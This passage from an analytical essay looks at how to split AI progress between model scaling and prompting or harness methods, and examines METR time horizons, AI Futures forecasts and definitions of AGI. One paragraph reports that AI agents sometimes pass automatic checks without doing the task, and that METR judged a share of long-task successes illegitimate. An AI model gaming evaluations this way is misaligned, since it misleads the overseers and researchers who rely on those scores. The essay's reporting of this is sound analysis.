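| DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues credit about half the improvement to the model and half to the prompts, based on changing the model first. If the prompts change first, they account for only 12 per cent and the model for 88. Averaging the two orders gives the model 70 per cent.

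The pattern resembles the one in the invented example. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer, but those prompts barely improved DALL-E 2's results, and the gain of 0.0020 may be chance. So the new model's ability was not already present in the old one, hidden only by less detailed prompts. However, nobody had tuned the longer prompts for DALL-E 2, the total improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 was small (about a fifth of the typical spread in scores), and people wrote every prompt.

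A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts. The rewriting reduced the benefit of the newer model by 58 per cent, because GPT-4 added details that the target picture didn't have. An automatic method can therefore do worse than ordinary people who look at the result and try again.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found the opposite pattern in mathematics. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-4o solved 88 with a plain question and 97 with an elaborate set of rules for reasoning. GPT-5 solved 97 either way. The old model with the new method matched the new model, as anyone who believes in latent ability would predict. But GPT-5 missed only three problems, so the test was too easy to show what GPT-5 has that GPT-4o lacks. The crossed experiment needs problems hard enough that even the best combination of model and method fails many of them.

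Dividing the credit also requires a record of who invented the methods. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini built itself a harness for tests of reasoning about what other people believe, and its score rose by 0.17. Harnesses built by stronger models raised its score by up to 0.31. Nearly half of the largest gain therefore depended on a stronger model, although that part would also count as a gain from methods. The most useful harnesses moved parts of the reasoning into code, so they may have added some ability as well as helping the model use what it already had.

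Two other experiments each cover one part of the design. In one, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made very fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. A large budget therefore didn't bring the older models up to the newer ones' results, though a different method might have helped them more.

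The other experiment removed a method from a new model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra probably still succeeds half the time on tasks that take people between 15 and 40 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, managed tasks of about 40 minutes with its reasoning, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but it suggests that training has enabled Astra to do, without written reasoning, some of what an older model could do only by reasoning at length.

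### How each answer changes a forecast

If general ability is already latent in today's models, its arrival depends on how soon people find the right methods, adopt them and make the results reliable. None of this has to wait for new chips or power stations, and it could happen quickly. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, jumped when its harness was changed. Historians might later date AGI to a model that people had thought fell short.

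If the ability comes from scale, the date of AGI depends on computation, electricity and money. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 100 times as much training computation as today's largest run. If developers quadruple the computation in their largest run every year, they will reach that level in 3.3 years. If a shortage of power or investment slows them to doubling it every year, it will take 6.6 years.

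*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that the length of task AI can handle was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes much of the difference to rapid growth in reinforcement learning. Developers can increase reinforcement learning this quickly only while it uses a small share of their total computation, so the essay expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is also the latest rate Faisal (2026) gives in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If his figure is right, the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

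If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, trend lines are little help in predicting when it will come, and they can be wrong in either direction. Someone who had extrapolated from the models before o1 would have missed the faster progress that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links to reasoning models. Extrapolating from reasoning models will overestimate future progress if those models stall on something like learning from experience.

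Forecasters who think scale and methods both matter can still underestimate progress if they add up the separate gains. In the invented table, the new model alone adds 30 points to the old score of 10, and the new methods alone add 15. Adding both gains to the old score gives 55, but the combination scores 80.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons, whose measurement is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, and the agent usually finishes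 them much faster.

The agents work without a human partner, but METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on practice tasks, so the trend reflects improvements in both models and methods. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses probably produced much of the recent gain. METR's comparison of harnesses provides little support for this claim, since Claude Code and Codex did no better than simpler ones, but it doesn't rule out gains from tools that all these harnesses share.

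Marcus has a better argument about reliability. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon was about four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the first figure is exactly 16 and the curve has its usual shape, which treats each doubling of task length as an equal step, then for a task that takes a person t hours

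chance of success = 16 / (16 + t)

This gives 94 per cent for a one-hour task. For a 95 per cent chance of success, the task can be no longer than about 50 minutes, and for 99 per cent, about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, so the ten-minute figure is only an extrapolation. Still, it shows how much a forecast depends on the reliability required. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, reaching 16 hours at 80 per cent takes another eight months, and at 99 per cent more than two years.

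Trying again can make up only part of the difference. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even a user who recognised every correct answer could therefore raise the model's success rate only to about two-thirds by retrying. To solve the remaining third, the user would have to change the method or contribute something.

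The score also depends on how METR treats cheating. An agent may satisfy the automatic check without doing the task, so programs and people look for suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged at least 16 per cent of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate in a risk report of May 2026. If the same share of Mythos's long successes were cheats that the reviewers had missed, counting them as failures would cut its 50 per cent horizon from 16 hours to about 11. That is a little over two months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

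Other uncertainties are larger. Metavert gives an error range of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos, since only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, mostly because older models scored lower on the new set and newer ones scored higher.

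METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal, relying on a report in The Information, writes that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A human partner still has most to add in these parts of research.

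### Time horizons in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of ways they differ from real work, including that they are scored automatically and involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. The human testers also lacked background knowledge of each task, so someone who knew the project would have needed less time.

Naam has tried to measure the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, the models can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, even though he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests.

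If real work simply lagged behind the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months at a doubling every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Part of this may be due to the researchers handing over harder work as they come to trust the models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* still shows considerable progress. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. A single time horizon does not show such differences,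 and a forecast of full automation depends on the kind of work that is slowest to automate.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

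The group was already uneasy about relying on METR's horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI. They subtract one, so that zero means no help, and assume the remainder keeps doubling. An uplift of 1.5 would then grow to 2, 3 and 5.

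Their dates moved much closer in November, after METR studied Anthropic from the inside. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

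In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

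The new forecast depends heavily on how METR divided the credit. If AI caused most of the acceleration, better AI should speed up progress again, but an acceleration caused by spending will last only as long as the spending does. METR is confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

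These forecasts also extrapolate from uplift, which describes people working with AI, to milestones that describe AI working without them. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mainly assists with research there rather than contributing fully autonomously. If 5 per cent of the work still needs a person, the whole can't go more than 20 times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. The extrapolation therefore assumes that the human share will shrink to almost nothing. That happened in chess, but METR's results on judgement suggest it hasn't yet happened in research.

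In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This seems more reasonable than treating 2027 as the expected date, since a single, heavily redacted study moved the forecast so much.

### Whether a human partner counts

Every forecast of AGI needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. A great deal of money once depended on such a rule for OpenAI and Microsoft. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts that Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any such declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the rule with fixed dates.

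Public forecasts still depend on rules of this kind, and most leave no room for a human partner.

| Measure or forecast | What has to happen | Does a system that needs a human partner count? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | An agent completes tasks of a given length at a given reliability; no threshold for AGI | No |
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI for coding | Not if the partner is a software engineer, though researchers may still direct the work |
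| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | No |
| AI that automates white-collar work | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | No |

The two company milestones compare AI alone with people alone, not with people and AI working together. A company could therefore reach both milestones while its researchers still improved the results, and it might sensibly keep those researchers.

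The forecasting website Metaculus also excludes help from a human partner. Its long-running questions about general AI require a single software system to pass a list of tests by itself, including a Turing test. They also exclude a set of specialised programs combined just for the tests, which could matter for a model that depends on an elaborate harness. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with a strong record of prediction, so the definition in its question determines what counts. A definition that requires AI to outperform professionals at their own jobs would exclude a system that needs a professional's help.

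None of these forecasts can therefore confirm or refute the claim that a person and a model already form a general intelligence together. A forecast about the pair would need its own rule. For example, it could predict when randomly chosen adults using a standard model will match experts across most kinds of intellectual work, on tasks that neither the adults nor the model can do alone. Without the last condition, a model that needed no help would pass the test regardless of who used it.
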